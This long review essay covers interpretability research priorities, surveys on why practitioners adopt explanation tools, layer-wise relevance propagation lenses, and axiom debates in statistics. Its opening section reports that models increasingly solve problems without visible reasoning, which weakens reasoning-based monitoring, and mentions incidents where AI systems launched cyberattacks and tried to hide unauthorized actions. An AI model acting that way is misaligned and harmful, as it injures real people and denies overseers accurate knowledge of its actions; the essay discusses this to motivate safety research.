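Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that Anthropic's team had changed its focus substantially over the past year. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. It still does basic research on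 how models think and generalize.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes tools that inspect activations directly more urgent. The lesson of Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment is also limited, because the researchers could explain Gemini's behavior easily only because its written reasoning revealed the confusion. A model that reasons silently would not provide that evidence.

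Lindsey also points to incidents in which Claude and other systems have launched cyberattacks on real people and systems, or have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic needs to find out why and explain it publicly. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability.

### What the critiques changed

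Negative results clearly contributed to Google DeepMind's decision to do less work on SAEs, as Nanda and colleagues say themselves. They add that they would have struggled to reach that conclusion with any confidence without testing SAEs on proxy tasks. General arguments seem to have had less effect. A longtime skeptic of mechanistic interpretability left it out of a 2021 agenda for safety research, and later commented on the December post that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. Yet the field's largest investment in SAEs came after 2021, and the DeepMind team changed course when its own predictions failed.

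The null-model studies probably mattered less to that decision. Korznikov and colleagues published theirs in 2026, after the team had changed direction. Heap and colleagues' 2025 study added to the doubts about automated scores, but the team attributes its decision mainly to SAEs' failures on practical tasks.

Other reasons for the broader pivot had little to do with SAEs. Nanda and colleagues cite rapid progress in AI, which created new safety problems and made it possible to study old ones on real models. They also expect powerful AI fairly soon, which makes research that would take a long time to become useful less attractive. Someone who expects decades of slow progress could accept all the negative results and still keep working on a complete explanation of neural networks.

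Lindsey says Anthropic is doing more immediate work because its models have changed and it needs to investigate incidents. Both reasons would have increased demand for quick answers even if SAEs had passed every test, but they would also have favored SAEs if SAEs had been the best tool for audits. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, a failing safety test created an urgent need, and a simple steering vector met it at least as well as an SAE could have.

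The critiques may have had a more lasting effect on how researchers evaluate new proposals. Tigges and colleagues compare neurons with random directions and test whether descriptions of the neurons predict when they will be active. Heap and colleagues had recommended routine random baselines the year before. The SAE studies are not the only source of this practice, because other researchers had used such controls for saliency maps since 2018. But researchers who claim that neurons are interpretable now have to make a comparison that was missing from many early claims about SAE features.

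## Evidence on why people adopt interpretability tools

Most users of interpretability tools never explain their choices, although Google DeepMind's team did explain publicly why it cut back on sparse autoencoders. Evidence about what persuades users therefore has to come from surveys, interviews and the histories of particular methods. This evidence suggests that axioms don't decide which tools people use. Some users cite axioms, but more give practical reasons, and one method that violates an axiom has recently returned to safety research.

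### Reasons that users give

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked their 34 respondents why they had chosen a particular explanation method for a recent project. Respondents could give several reasons.

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Popular | 47.1% |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% |
| Easy for the end user to work with | 23.5% |

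The researchers conclude that availability and community norms influence adoption more than formal guarantees do. But none of the possible answers mentioned formal guarantees. Someone who chose "rigorous research and testing" might have been thinking of a theorem, a benchmark or a trial with real users. The question was also about choosing a method within a class, so the answers cannot explain why someone used feature attribution instead of a sparse autoencoder.

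The survey also had only 34 respondents, of whom 18 cited ease of implementation and 10 cited rigorous research. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval for the share citing rigorous research would run from about 17% to 46%. The sample was not random, 70.6% of respondents came from universities, and only four had used mechanistic interpretability, so the results are weak evidence about AI safety researchers. However, people who misreport their reasons usually do so to look better, which would make rigor seem more important than it was.

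Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, recalls that the survey team had organized a workshop on practical uses of explanations and received surprisingly few papers about them. The survey was meant to find out whether the useful work was happening unseen in industry or applied fields, not to test theories of adoption.

Popularity also doesn't fully explain why people adopt a method, because something must have made the method popular. SHAP's axioms may have persuaded the people who first wrote software for it, taught it and recommended it. The axioms would then have partly influenced a user who later picked SHAP for its documentation, without the user knowing it. A survey of users cannot detect this influence.

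The same researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 papers in their literature review. By its count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% tested faithfulness, 11% included a study with human users and 11% formally defined what explainability requires. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

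The figure for definitions suggests that most explainability research does not start from a precise account of its goal. The figure does not show how often papers argue from axioms, because a paper can recommend Integrated Gradients for its axioms without defining explainability. The researchers are wary of such arguments, and their checklist for future papers lists "axiomatic claims with no evidence" as a common pitfall.

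### Users who cite axioms

People do sometimes give formal reasons for choosing between conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then ran an online study in which 25 participants, about half of them from universities, compared pairs of explanations for a model that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Whenever participants saw a disagreement, they said which explanation they would rely on and why.

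Of the reasons participants gave, 33% concerned the method itself, such as its theory, its stability or how recently it was published. Another 32% were that one explanation fit the participant's intuition better, and 23% were that SHAP or LIME (which approximates a model near one input with a simpler model) suits tabular data.

Some participants cited theoretical guarantees. One preferred Integrated Gradients to SmoothGrad because they considered it more rigorous "based on the paper and axioms." Another considered SHAP more rigorous than LIME in theory. A third said that in everyday work they favored methods with "underlying theoretical justifications," such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

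These answers are the most direct evidence that axioms influence users, but the study may have encouraged such answers. Its introductory page described Integrated Gradients as a change to the gradient method "to satisfy two axioms" and linked to the original papers. Participants also saw the explanations only as bar charts of seven features and had no way to test them, so they had little besides formal arguments to judge them by.

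Theory is a poor explanation for the most popular choice. Participants picked a version of SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, more often than any other method. Their most common reasons were that it suits tabular data (36%) and that it was familiar (25%). Another 14% of the reasons were that it is a better algorithm overall.

Krishna and colleagues also asked how people settle such disagreements at work. Of the 14 participants who had run into them, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as how well grounded a method's theory was, how recent its paper was, and whether it had a well-documented package on GitHub. Five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline finding, that 86% of responses showed no principled way of resolving disagreements, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

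### Trust in a tool that someone else chose

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use a tool the researchers had assigned them, either SHAP or software for generalized additive models. These models are simple enough that a user can plot the effect of each feature separately.

The exercise contained six problems of the kind data scientists meet at work. For example, the researchers had changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the people who earned more than $50,000, which made predicted income jump at that age. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six. One participant saw the jump at 38, could not explain it, and decided that it "makes sense" because the tool showed it so clearly.

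Participants trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular. One reasoned that a publicly available tool like SHAP "must be doing something right." All participants had received a tutorial that briefly covered the mathematics, but none of those quoted in the paper mentions a theoretical guarantee. One SHAP user could not work out how the tool calculated its scores, grew skeptical and stopped relying on it.

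Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. Compared with those who saw the correct charts, these participants had less confidence in the model, but they rated the explanations as no less reasonable and were about as willing to deploy the model.

Because the researchers assigned the tools, the study shows why people trust a tool once they have it, not why they choose one. This difference is important in organizations where one team selects software for others to use, because the axioms might matter to that team even if nobody else reads them.

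### Whether mathematics persuades by itself

In 2012, the Swedish mathematician Kimmo Eriksson tested whether meaningless mathematics can impress readers. He showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two research papers and added a sentence with an irrelevant equation to one of them. On average, participants rated the research higher when its abstract included the equation. The effect did not appear among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, the group most like interpretability researchers.

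A similar finding failed to replicate. Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported in 2014 that a trivial chart made people more likely to believe that a drug worked. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen ran four replications and found that the chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. This does not refute Eriksson, who tested equations rather than charts, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on one experiment of this kind.

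The experiment also differs from the case of Integrated Gradients because Eriksson's equation had nothing to do with the research, whereas the axioms describe properties that the method has. Completeness may therefore be a good reason for a reader to prefer Integrated Gradients.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticized "mathiness," the use of mathematics to impress or obscure rather than clarify. One form is a theorem that is relevant to the topic but does not support the paper's main claim. Steinhardt admitted to including such material in one of his own earlier papers.

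Another of their examples is Adam, an algorithm for training neural networks. The paper that introduced it included a proof for simpler problems than the ones people mainly use it for, and the proof turned out to be wrong. Adam remained popular because people could see that it trained their networks well. Users of an attribution method rarely get such clear feedback, so a theorem may carry more weight with them.

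### The return of layer-wise relevance propagation

In 2017, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan criticized layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit for an output backward through the network, for violating implementation invariance. In 2026, researchers built LRP into two tools for reading the internal states of language models.

Both tools improve on the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates activations into words. Anthropic explains that, for every word in a model's vocabulary, the J-lens finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to output that word later. If a model processes "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is," the lens may show "Mars" in a middle layer, even though the answer is "red." Researchers build the lens by using gradients to measure how small changes in a layer would affect the final layer, then averaging over many texts.

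In early layers, the J-lens often produces meaningless words. *R-lens* suggests that errors may build up as the gradient travels back through the network. It replaces the ordinary gradient with LRP in parts of the calculation and keeps the rest of the method the same.

Many language models use a function called SiLU, which multiplies a number z by a factor σ(z) between 0 and 1. At z = −2, the factor is about 0.12 and the output is about −0.24. The ordinary gradient there is about −0.09, and multiplying it by z gives about +0.18, which has the opposite sign to the output. LRP treats the factor as fixed at 0.12, so multiplying it by z gives −0.24, which matches the output.

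A second LRP rule applies when the network multiplies two numbers, such as 3 and 4. LRP assigns 6 to each number, while the same gradient calculation assigns the full 12 to each, for a total of 24. The LRP rule violates implementation invariance in the same way as Deep SHAP, because each feature's share depends on the order in which the network multiplies the features.

The researchers tested the R-lens on prompts where they expected a particular unstated word to appear, such as the correct spelling of a misspelled word, and counted how often that word was among the lens's top ten. The R-lens did better than the J-lens on every model except the smallest of each of the two types tested, and its advantage was largest on the biggest model. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens showed it at layer 14.

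Readable words alone would be weak evidence, since a lens could produce plausible words that the model does not use. The researchers therefore removed each lens's direction for the unstated word from the models' activations on 30 questions. On nearly all the models, accuracy fell much more when they removed the R-lens's direction than when they removed the J-lens's.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced the J++ lens, which Kola Ayonrinde developed with Jack Lindsey in the company's fellowship program. It takes LRP from the R-lens, fits a separate map to each cluster of similar activations, mostly discards the clusters that give poor results, and filters out spurious words. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, though the company asks readers to treat the work as preliminary. Because the J++ lens changes several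 things at once, the R-lens is better evidence that LRP itself helps.

LRP was already coming back into use. *AttnLRP* (2024) adapted it to the type of network used in language models and argued that it was faithful and computationally efficient. *RelP* then used it to find circuits, substituting it for noisier gradients in a fast approximation of activation patching. LRP's failure to satisfy implementation invariance was a poor reason to reject it for this work, since these researchers want to know how a particular network computes its answer. The 2019 proof by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf is also a weak objection here, because it concerned methods that pass back only positive contributions, while the R-lens lets positive and negative ones mix.

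Formal reasoning still contributed to the R-lens. Its rules come from the principle that total credit should stay the same from one layer to the next, which closely resembles the completeness axiom. The principle provided a way to change the gradient, and experiments showed that the change helped. This is a more modest role for an axiom than proving that only one method is acceptable.

The case shows that violating an axiom is not enough to end a method's use. The 2017 objection may still have had an effect, because safety researchers might have taken up LRP sooner without it. The lenses may also be less useful on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that, at all 11 layers tested, the J-lens did worse than the older logit lens, which applies the model's final step directly to earlier activations.

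### Software, prestige and funding

The lenses may have spread because they are easy to try, as well as because of better results. *Jacobian Lens*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers ready-made lenses that people can load with Anthropic's software, and the R-lens and J++ lens can each replace a J-lens without other changes.

Convenience can keep a method in use even when it has little theory behind it. The statistician Leo Breiman proposed measuring a feature's importance by how much a model's accuracy drops without it. Software estimates this drop by shuffling the feature's values. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, note that Breiman never worked toward a satisfactory theoretical definition of importance. They cite Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch, who had criticized the technique and who said it lasted because it takes little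 computation, works with any model, needs no tuning and is easy to explain.

Hancox-Li and Kumar think Breiman's stature also helped his general approach prevail. This is a reasonable reading, but nobody can observe what would have happened if someone less famous had proposed the approach. They also criticize axiomatic arguments for calling properties "desirable" without specifying for whom or for what purpose.

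In the discussion of Google DeepMind's change of direction, the longtime skeptic who called the outcome foreseeable also pointed to prestige, blaming a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah for the long dominance of mechanistic interpretability. The comment is not enough to separate the effect of Olah's reputation from the appeal of the research, which had produced striking early results. Despite Olah's prestige, Google DeepMind's researchers cut back on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still using them.

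Outsiders also do not accept everything a prominent laboratory proposes. Anthropic presented the J-lens alongside a theory that the activity it reads resembles a "global workspace," an idea from research on human consciousness. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens finds something significant and helps make models safer, and treats these findings as more important than whether the comparison is accurate.

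A laboratory's priorities and funding can affect adoption before anyone evaluates a tool. Anthropic's fellowship program supported the J++ lens as well as Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons. Fellows can still reject a tool that works badly, but the program influences which tools skilled researchers spend months on.

### Data that could separate the explanations

All of these explanations fit the J++ lens, because a prominent laboratory supported it, released the software and reported better results. Telling the explanations apart requires cases where they predict different things.

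| If this drives adoption | Use of a method should |
|---|---|
| Formal guarantees | Fall when someone finds an error in the proof, even if the method's output stays the same |
| Measured performance | Follow test results, including for methods from unknown researchers |
| Software | Rise when a popular library adds the method |
| Prestige | Grow faster when a famous researcher or laboratory endorses it |
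| Priorities and funding | Fall when a program ends, even if the tool works as well as before |

Integrated Gradients offers an unusually clean test of the first prediction because the 2021 and 2022 corrections to its uniqueness theorem did not change the software or its saliency maps. A later fall in use relative to similar methods would mean that the proof had mattered to someone. If use did not fall, either users did not care about the proof or they never heard about the error. A short survey could distinguish between these two explanations.

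Such a test needs monthly records of how often people run each method, and these records are hard to find. Hugging Face, for instance, does not track downloads of the ready-made J-lenses, according to their page on the site.

An experiment could measure persuasion more directly. Researchers would choose between tools for a task with a known answer, such as finding a goal that someone had trained into a model. The organizers would randomly vary whether a tool's description included a relevant theorem, an irrelevant one or none, whether it named a famous laboratory, and whether the tool came with working software. The researchers' choices would then show how much each factor mattered, even if they didn't know or admit their own reasons.

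Laboratories could collect evidence that outsiders cannot. Before seeing a tool's results, teams could record why they are trying it, and later they could record why they kept or dropped it. These records would include the many tools that never appear in a paper or a system card.

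## Axioms in disputes over statistical methods

Records of why people adopt interpretability tools are scarce and recent, but statisticians have argued from axioms in print for more than 70 years, which is long enough to see whether a proof changed what people did. Statistics also has a clear case of a natural requirement that rules out a better method.

### Birnbaum's derivation of the likelihood principle

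Suppose a coin lands heads nine times and tails three times, and someone wants to know whether it favors heads. A significance test produces a p-value, the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least this favorable to heads. If the experimenter planned 12 tosses, 299 of the 4,096 possible sequences have nine or more heads, so p = 0.073.

If the experimenter instead planned to stop at the third tail, a result at least this extreme is one in which the first 11 tosses contain at most two tails. This happens in 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences, so p = 0.033. At the usual cutoff of 0.05, the same tosses are significant under this plan but not the other.

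The likelihood function gives the probability of the observed 9 heads and 3 tails for each possible value of θ, the coin's chance of landing heads. It is 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³ if the plan was 12 tosses and 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³ if the plan was to stop at the third tail. The first is four times the second at every θ, so the ratio of the likelihoods of any two values of θ is the same under both plans. According to the likelihood principle, results with proportional likelihood functions are the same evidence about θ. The experimenter's plan is then irrelevant, and a p-value cannot measure evidence because it depends on the plan.

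Few statisticians who were not already Bayesians accepted this principle. In 1962, Allan Birnbaum derived it from two principles that many of them did accept. As Giere (1977) explains in *Allan Birnbaum's Conception of Statistical Evidence*, Birnbaum wrote Ev(E, x) for the "evidential meaning" of outcome x in experiment E. He did not define this quantity directly, but stated conditions under which two evidential meanings are equal:

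- Sufficiency: a summary of the data carries the same evidence as the full data if, once someone knows the summary, the remaining details reveal nothing more about θ.
- Conditionality: if a random device unrelated to θ chooses which experiment to run, the result carries the same evidence as if that experiment had been the only option.

Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, show why conditionality is appealing. Suppose an instrument reads exactly 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability, and someone takes two readings. If they differ, the true value is certainly the midpoint. If they agree, one can only guess whether the true value is 1 higher or 1 lower, and the guess is right half the time. Over many repetitions this procedure is right 75% of the time, but it would be silly to report 75% confidence after seeing whether the readings agree.

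The proof adds an imaginary experiment in which a fair coin, separate from the one under study, decides between the two tossing plans. Suppose a report gives nine heads and three tails but leaves out the plan. The probability that the plan was to toss 12 times is then 220/(220 + 55), or 4/5, whatever θ is. Learning the plan would therefore add no information about θ, so by sufficiency the result is the same evidence under either plan within the imaginary experiment. By conditionality, it is also the same evidence as it would have been if its own plan had been the only one. The two original results are therefore equal as evidence. The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihoods.

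Berger and Wolpert point out that the conclusion counts against most standard non-Bayesian measures of evidence, including confidence levels and error rates. Bayesian methods are consistent with it because they use the data only through the likelihood of each θ, which they multiply by a prior probability. If every θ is equally plausible at the start, the probability that the coin favors tails after nine heads and three tails is 0.046 under either plan. The Bayesian statistician Leonard Savage called Birnbaum's paper "a landmark in statistics."

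### Challenges to the proof

Durbin (1970) raised an early objection in *On Birnbaum's Theorem on the Relation Between Sufficiency, Conditionality and Likelihood*, showing that the proof fails if conditionality applies only to what remains in the minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary that keeps all the information about θ. In the imaginary experiment, that summary omits the plan. But this restriction needs its own justification, because the coin that chose the plan has no more to do with θ than any other random device.

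Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, argues that the theorem leaves out a hypothesis. Under each principle, certain pairs of results are equivalent, but neither principle directly pairs the two original coin results. Birnbaum connects them through a chain of other pairs, which requires that if a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a is equivalent to c. However, an experiment can contain several features that act like the random choice of plan, and conditioning on different ones can lead to different analyses. A statistician who accepts the chaining must treat all of those analyses as equivalent. Evans concludes that the corrected theorem is "almost vacuous."

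The philosopher Deborah Mayo made a different objection in 2014. She interprets conditionality as an instruction to judge a result by the experiment that produced it. In the imaginary experiment, the p-value would be 0.053, the average for the two plans. A statistician who follows Mayo's interpretation reports the p-value for the plan that was used, 0.073 or 0.033, instead of the average, and so does not have to treat the two results as equal.

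*Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) replies to Mayo that Birnbaum's conditionality principle states an equivalence, and that she refuted a different claim. *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (2017) also defends the proof, but argues that Mayo changed the definition of sufficiency. Evans (2014), in a separate comment with the same title as the first reply, doubts that either Mayo's arguments or his own 1986 paper with two colleagues completely disposes of the theorem.

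The defenders are right about the logic, because Birnbaum wrote his premises as equalities, and equalities can be chained. But Evans and Mayo do show that a statistician can condition on the experiment actually performed, as many do, without accepting everything that Birnbaum's version of conditionality implies.

### Accepting the proof and keeping the tests

A statistician can also accept the theorem and still use p-values. In *Evidential Meaning and Methods of Inference*, Gandenberger (2012) considers the proof valid and its premises compelling, but denies that it rules out frequentist methods, which judge a procedure by how often it would err over many repetitions. In *Blogging Birnbaum's Proof* (Gandenberger and Hennig, 2013), he suggests that frequentists should answer with Mayo's 1996 argument that the likelihood principle does not let researchers control long-run error rates. Someone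 who tests accumulating data five times at the 5% level has roughly a 14% chance of at least one false positive. A regulator may care more about limiting such errors than about drawing the same conclusion from equivalent evidence.

Birnbaum came to a similar view. *A perfect time to binge read the strong likelihood principle* (2020) reports that he backtracked a little even in the published discussion of his 1962 paper. According to Giere, by 1964 he no longer thought that the likelihood principle was an adequate account of statistical evidence. He wanted any account of evidence to make strong evidence against a true hypothesis improbable, and he had found that this conflicts with conditionality. In 1969 he described himself as "without even consistent criteria for adequacy for such a concept." He came to favor studying such questions through real scientific cases, and worked through one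 in genetics.

This change of mind was reasonable, because a valid proof shows that the premises and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true, but it does not show which to give up. Berger and Wolpert, who support the principle, report that most statisticians ignored it, partly because its consequences seemed too absurd to be worth studying. They concede that most classical procedures work very well much of the time, so practitioners had little reason to look for a replacement.

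### Savage's axioms for rational choice

Savage had published a more direct argument for Bayesian methods in 1954. It starts from choices between acts whose results depend on uncertain events. One of his seven axioms requires a consistent ranking of acts, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two acts have the same result when some event occurs, the choice between them must not depend on what that result is. Under a further axiom, the size of the prize must not affect which of two events a person would rather bet on.

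Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all seven axioms chooses as if they assigned a probability to every event and a utility, or numerical value, to every result, and always picked the act with the highest expected utility. Their conditional choices then follow Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities with new data. Statisticians call a person or method that meets such requirements coherent. In *The Distinction between Inference and Decision* (1977), the Bayesian Dennis Lindley calls the standard theory of hypothesis tests "technically incoherent" because its calculations use data that nobody observed.

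Daniel Ellsberg challenged the sure-thing principle in 1961 with bets on an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The table shows what each of the four bets pays for each color.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, because they know the odds of winning A and D. But the two choices differ only in the payment on yellow, which is $0 for both A and B and $100 for both C and D. Changing that shared payment should not reverse the preference. No set of probabilities fits both preferences, since preferring A to B implies that red is more likely than black, and preferring D to C implies the opposite.

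Savage's supporters can answer that the axioms describe how people should choose, not how they do. This is a fair reply to someone who broke the axioms by careless mistake. It is weaker against people who understand that their choices conflict with the axioms and still want to avoid unknown odds, because they reject the claim that people should choose as the axioms require.

The axioms also do not determine the prior. Lindley acknowledges that two people who agree on the likelihood may disagree about the prior and therefore reach different conclusions. The theorem makes each person's judgments internally consistent, but not necessarily accurate. Similarly, uniqueness theorems for attribution can single out a formula without specifying a baseline.

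### Why most statisticians were unmoved

In *Why Isn't Everyone a Bayesian?* (Efron, 1986), the statistician Bradley Efron explained why Bayesian methods remained uncommon despite what he granted was their philosophical superiority. He gave four practical reasons:

- Non-Bayesian methods, especially Ronald Fisher's, gave answers almost automatically.
- They paid more attention to building a model before drawing conclusions from it.
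- They let a statistician solve one part of a complicated problem separately.
- Frequentists had claimed the high ground of scientific objectivity.

Efron did not consider any of these obstacles insurmountable.

Lindley responded sharply in the same journal issue. *The Efron transition?* (2017) quotes him as writing that most statisticians knew only "a parody of the Bayesian argument," which attached a woolly prior to the usual frequentist methods. In his view, they saw that the parody was absurd and dismissed the coherent approach along with it. His reply may answer some of Efron's examples, but it does little to help an analyst who needs a result quickly and has no practical way to calculate one.

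That calculation was often the obstacle. To turn a prior times a likelihood into probabilities, a statistician has to divide by the total of that product over all possible parameter values. With dozens of parameters, this usually means an integral that nobody can solve. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the integral by having a computer move randomly through the possible values. For each small move it proposes, the computer calculates the ratio of the prior times the likelihood at the new position to that at the old one, and uses this ratio to decide whether to move. The unknown total cancels out of the ratio. Over a long run, the computer visits each region in proportion to its probability.

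Physicists had used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) algorithms since the 1950s, but statisticians took them up widely only after 1990. In *On Efron's "Frequentist Accuracy of Bayesian Estimates"*, McKinney (2015) recounts Efron's 2015 statement that the popularity of MCMC had advanced Bayesian applications over the previous two decades. This is one expert's judgment, but the timing supports it, since the available computers and algorithms changed between 1954 and 1995 while Savage's axioms did not.

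In *Bayesians, Frequentists, and Scientists*, Efron (2005) expected datasets with thousands of parameters to require a combination of Bayesian and frequentist ideas. In *Bayesian Statistics Then and Now*, Gelman (2010) thinks that a method's quality depends less on its philosophy than on what information it lets people use.

The spread of Bayesian methods also did not mean that statisticians had accepted Savage's axioms. *Comment on article by Gelman* (2008) stresses that using prior distributions is not at all the same as being coherent in Savage's sense. Efron himself came to use Bayesian analysis when he had genuine prior information, but when he did not, he wanted to check it with other methods. In a 2008 commentary on Efron's paper, Wasserman judged that frequentist thinking still dominated statistics, although Bayesian thinking was much more common in machine learning.

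The formal arguments persuaded some influential statisticians. Savage said he came to take Bayesian statistics seriously only through the likelihood principle, and Berger and Wolpert say the same of many other Bayesians. These statisticians kept developing Bayesian methods when the methods were still hard to use, so the axioms may have indirectly affected later users who never read them.

### The James–Stein estimator

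An estimator is unbiased if its errors average to zero over many repetitions. This sounds like a property any good estimator should have. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate p unknown quantities, θ₁ to θₚ, from one measurement of each, X₁ to Xₚ. The measurement errors are independent and follow a bell curve with variance 1. The obvious estimate of each θᵢ is Xᵢ. It is unbiased, and no other unbiased estimator has a smaller expected squared error. Summed over all p estimates, the expected squared error is p.

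In 1956, Charles Stein proved that when p is at least 3, some other estimator has a lower total error whatever the true values are. He and Willard James published a formula for one in 1961:

θ̂ᵢ = [1 − (p − 2) / (X₁² + … + Xₚ²)] × Xᵢ

If the five measurements are 3, −1, 2, 1 and 0, their squares add up to 15, and the factor in brackets is 1 − 3/15 = 0.8. The estimates are therefore 2.4, −0.8, 1.6, 0.8 and 0. The estimator is biased because it pulls every measurement toward zero.

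The bias is worth accepting because shrinking the measurements also shrinks their random errors. If someone multiplies every measurement by a fixed number c, the total expected error is

c²p + (1 − c)²(θ₁² + … + θₚ²)

The first term comes from random error and the second from bias. With five quantities whose squares add up to 20, choosing c = 0.8 gives 3.2 + 0.8 = 4, compared with 5 for the unbiased estimate. In practice nobody knows the sum of the squared true values, so the James–Stein formula uses the measurements as a guide to it when choosing the factor. If all the true values are zero, the formula's total expected error is 2 however many quantities there are. If they are far from zero, its expected error is only slightly lower than that of the unbiased estimate, but it is never higher.

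James and Stein's guarantee applies only to the total error across all the estimates. If one true value is large and the others are near zero, shrinking can make the estimate of the large one worse, and someone who cares only about that value may prefer the plain measurement. Unbiasedness can therefore be a sensible requirement for some purposes, but anyone who required it of every estimator would have excluded James and Stein's without comparing the errors.

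### Tukey's and Le Cam's warnings

John Tukey thought statisticians were too attached to proofs that a method is the best possible. In *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962), he preferred an approximate answer to the right question over "an exact answer to the wrong question, which can always be made precise." He wanted analysts to use mathematical results to inform their judgment, not to certify a method as valid.

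In one of his examples, 90% of the observations have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 10%, the bad measurements, have a standard deviation of 3. The bad measurements contribute 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 to the variance, as much as all the good ones together, so they nearly double the variance of the mean. The standard methods based on the mean are provably optimal when the data follow a bell curve exactly, but an analyst's data may not. When extreme values are more common than in a bell curve, the median or a mean that leaves out the most extreme observations can do better.

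Lucien Le Cam made a related case against maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. *Maximum Likelihood* (Le Cam, 1990) discusses an example by Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott that amounts to weighing many objects twice each to estimate the variance of a scale's readings. Maximum likelihood estimates the objects' unknown weights along with the variance. If the true variance is 4, the estimate approaches 2 as the number of objects grows. Using only the difference between each object's two readings discards information but leads to the right answer.

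Le Cam then lists several principles. The first is "Do not trust any principle," including the others on the list. The next is to be clear about what one wants to estimate, which he illustrates with an invented story. Paul has 26 years of flood records and must estimate the flood level that a river has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding in any year. His boss insists on maximum likelihood because Fisher showed it was best. But Paul finds many curves that fit the records about equally well and give very different flood levels. Proving that a method is best for one curve would not tell him which curve to use.

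### Estimates have targets and explanations may not

Some of this history applies directly to explanation methods. When a derivation is valid, anyone who rejects its conclusion has to dispute its premises, and requiring an attractive property can rule out a useful method. Paul's difficulty also resembles that of a researcher who finds several circuits that reproduce a model's behavior but imply different effects of deleting a component.

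The James–Stein result applies less directly to attributions. Statisticians could settle the dispute over unbiasedness because each θᵢ has a true value, and they could calculate how far a biased or unbiased estimate was likely to be from it. An attribution often has no such true value. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, for example, divide the credit for min(x₁, x₂) differently, and there is no true attribution against which to measure the error of either. Researchers would have to specify what attributions should measure before they could show that dropping completeness makes them more accurate.

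Birnbaum's problem is closer to that of attribution, because evidential meaning has no independently known value either. He could only say when two results should have the same evidential meaning. Implementation invariance similarly requires equal attributions for networks that compute the same function. Statisticians were still disputing Birnbaum's premises more than 50 years after his paper, whereas anyone who accepts total squared error as the goal can check James and Stein's result by simulation.

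Researchers can check some explanations against a correct answer if they ask a narrower question. For example, anyone can run a credit-scoring model to check whether raising an applicant's income would raise the score, and an experimenter who planted a goal in a network knows which goal it was. For questions like these, researchers can treat an axiom as statisticians came to treat unbiasedness, and measure what they gain or lose by giving it up.

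## Tests with known answers in applied statistics

In a simulation, the statistician chooses the true values, but with real data the truth is usually unknown. Applied statisticians have sometimes tested their methods on real data for which a more reliable method had already given the answer, or on real data in which there was nothing to find. These tests exposed serious errors in standard methods, but many users were slow to change their practice.

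### A training program with a randomized trial

In the mid-1970s, a US program called National Supported Work gave temporary jobs and counseling to people who struggled to find work, including women on welfare, former drug addicts and people with criminal records. Its administrators assigned qualified applicants at random to a job or to a control group that got no help, so the difference between the two groups' later earnings is a trustworthy estimate of the program's effect. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, estimated the effect at $886 a year for men and $851 for women.

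Most training programs have no such control group. Economists therefore compared trainees with people in national surveys and used statistical methods to adjust for the differences. LaLonde tested these methods by replacing the trial's real control group with people from two surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS), and checking whether the methods still gave the trial's answer. The table shows some of the results for men.

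| Method | Randomized controls | PSID | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple difference in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
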